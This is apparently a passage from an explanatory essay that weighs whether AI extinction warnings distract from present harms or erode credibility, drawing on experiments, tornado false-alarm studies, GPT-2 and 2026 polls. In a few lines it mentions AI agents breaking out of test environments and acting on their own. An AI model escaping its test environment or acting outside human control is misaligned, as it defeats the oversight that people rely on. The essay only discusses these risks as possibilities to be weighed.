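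Three groups of participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

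Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which stopped them from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also adjusted the P values for the number of tests. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. By convention, an adjusted P value below 0.05 counts as significant.

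| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
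| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about existential risk slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. If the distraction objection were right about individuals, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, including the only one that is clearly significant.

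The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed significance after the adjustment and which a critic could fairly cite. But the third experiment tested the same question and found a small rise. Based on its P value, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a slight distraction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes evidently has little sympathy for extinction warnings, so it would be odd to suspect her of wanting this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which she called the warnings' subject "sci-fi doom".

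### What a short experiment leaves out

Participants gave their ratings soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or what years of such headlines do. The experiments also measured concern, which can be high for several risks at once, rather than how people divide limited time. A legislator could rate deepfakes and extinction both nine out of ten and still have time for a hearing on only one.

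Even there, distraction isn't certain. Suppose a parliament holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If extinction warnings raise the total to sixteen, with five about extinction, present harms get eleven hearings, one more than before. If the total stays at ten and five are about extinction, present harms lose half their hearings. To find out which happens, researchers would have to count hearings, news stories and grants over several years, and estimate what the totals would have been without the warnings.

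*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Officials discussed extinction in the White House and Downing Street in 2023, before Britain's AI Safety Summit, but that doesn't show they would otherwise have spent the time on biased algorithms. The bills that California's governor signed and vetoed in 2024 suggest that present harms could still take priority.

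In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A critic who says that it always does is wrong, but it may have done so in a particular ministry or newsroom. Showing that would require evidence from that institution.

Some people who want stricter AI policy object instead that extinction stories don't move anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and they report support for this from message tests with 1,063 respondents. The four researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical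 interest in what persuades people. A campaigner who follows their advice but worries mainly about extinction will face questions about candour, because the public won't be hearing the campaigner's main reason.

### Crying wolf

The second objection is that failed warnings will make people ignore a correct one. David Sacks has invoked the boy who cried wolf. In that fable a wolf does come, and the villagers lose their sheep because they have stopped listening, so the comparison is odd for anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary. A critic who accepts the risk has more reason to worry about false alarms than one who doesn't.

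Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms most thoroughly with tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared areas of the United States with more and fewer false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but not unusual difference), a similar tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people. The comparison allowed for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. The pattern is consistent with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, although the study did not directly observe people ignoring warnings.

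Survey evidence is more mixed. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may not do in a storm what they say they do, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. Still, the two studies together suggest that false alarms can lead to deaths without making most people ignore warnings.

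The lesson applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency, covers a small area and proves right or wrong within about an hour, so residents can learn how reliable such warnings are. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people who disagree with one another, and few include a date, so the public is more likely to judge them by a few famous cases.

### GPT-2 as a false alarm

Critics most often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its earlier caution now looks excessive.

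In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of OpenAI's full-sized model, and no flood of fake news followed. The danger was evidently small with or without OpenAI's restraint, so it is a weak defence to say that the precaution looks unnecessary because it worked.

But OpenAI had not warned that GPT-2 might kill anyone. It described the staged release as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its worry about machine-written propaganda was early but not baseless, since people have used later models to write propaganda. The episode is a fair reason to doubt a company that calls its newest model too dangerous to release, but it does little to discredit extinction forecasts from people who had nothing to do with GPT-2.

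### Why survival does not refute a 10% chance

Even an extinction warning with a deadline is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a warner says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and a sceptic says 0.1%. If everyone is alive ten years later, both will have expected it, since the warner gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99.9%. A listener who at first trusted the two figures equally should then be about 53% confident that the sceptic's was the better estimate, up from 50%. If the warner had said 99%, the listener should be about 99% confident.

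Listeners can learn more from a series of such warnings than from one. If a forecaster gives forty unrelated disasters a 10% chance each and none of them happens, listeners should stop trusting the forecaster, because an accurate one would see that result only about once or twice in a hundred such series. This test doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct warning. Every extinction warning that people can look back on will seem to have been a false alarm, whether the risk was large or tiny. Listeners therefore have to judge the speakers by their smaller predictions, such as how capable models will be in a given year or whether agents will break out of test environments.

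Most people won't do this arithmetic, and on 1 January 2031 many will count Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade as a failed prediction. People who give warnings can reduce the damage by stating a probability. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Those who saw the chance of freezing as well as the official advice followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Giving the probability helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. A public figure who says only that AI might kill everyone loses that benefit.

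### Are the warnings scaring young people away?

Andrew Ng thinks the warnings are already doing harm. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he described high-school students who were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and didn't want to be part of that. They were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company his fund has invested in. He asked whether talk of extinction was scaring students away from careers that would be good for them and for society.

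His evidence is anecdotal. He does not say how many students felt this way or whether any of them gave up the subject. The students were also already taking a course, so their remarks aren't evidence about those who never signed up.

Young Americans have soured on AI, but polls suggest that jobs are a major reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, while the share among people 65 and over rose only from 58% to 63% (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also links young people's growing concern to work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. None of these polls measured whether fear of extinction had changed young people's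 plans, so Ng could still be right about some of them. A proper test would follow students who did and didn't hear the warnings and compare what they went on to study.

Whether it is harmful for students to turn away from AI depends on the size of the risk. Ng thinks the extinction risk isn't real, so he sees every student who turns away as a loss. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think the student has made a decent moral choice. But that person should also worry that the warnings could drive away the students who care most about safety and leave those who care least to build AI.

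There is little sign of panic. In the same March report, Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it fell, and people don't usually use something more when they are panicking about it.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

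Quinnipiac University's second report titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even in a month full of warnings about machines escaping control, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Although 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

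The 73% who were concerned did not all think extinction likely. People can worry about a remote possibility because it would be so terrible, as a parent might worry about a rare disease. Respondents were also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, a very weak claim. Someone could honestly answer "very concerned" whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

There isn't enough evidence to credit these results to the September warnings. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented another poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", but that phrase means only that the poll came after the warnings. Showing an effect would require the same pollster to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them.

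The closest question is Quinnipiac's on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% of those polled said more harm and 34% said more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. Polls of this size can't reliably detect a change of less than about four points, so the warnings may have had a small effect, but they did not transform people's general opinion of AI.

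That opinion was already poor. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for Our World in Data, and in all of them more people took a negative view than a positive one. Pew, for example, found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pollsters ran four of the five surveys between March and July, before Coxon resigned, so his post can't explain those results. Gallup (2026) also found that opinion was already getting worse. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

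The same goes for the pace of development. In May, four months before the warnings, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The lower figure doesn't show that the warnings reassured people, because the pollsters recruit their respondents differently. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January that put the figure at 59%. Differences between polling firms are evidently large enough to hide a real change in opinion or to suggest one that didn't happen.

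Fear of extinction itself may have grown, but nobody can say by how much. YouGov (2025) found 43% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025. Quinnipiac's figure fifteen months later was thirty points higher. Much of that gap could come from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked about AI potentially threatening humanity's survival, which is a far weaker claim. YouGov also surveys volunteers who sign up online, and Roser left all such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. Using volunteers is less of a problem in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, since participants were randomly assigned the headlines they read.

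YouGov's own series is the better guide, and it doesn't show a steady rise. Concern was slightly lower in June 2025, at 43%, than in April 2023, at 46%. More recently, the change has depended on politics. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If the warnings had frightened everyone who heard them, concern should have risen among conservatives too. Perhaps fewer conservatives heard the warnings, or they trusted politicians who dismissed the danger.

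Quinnipiac's September poll is also relevant to lost credibility. It found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival.
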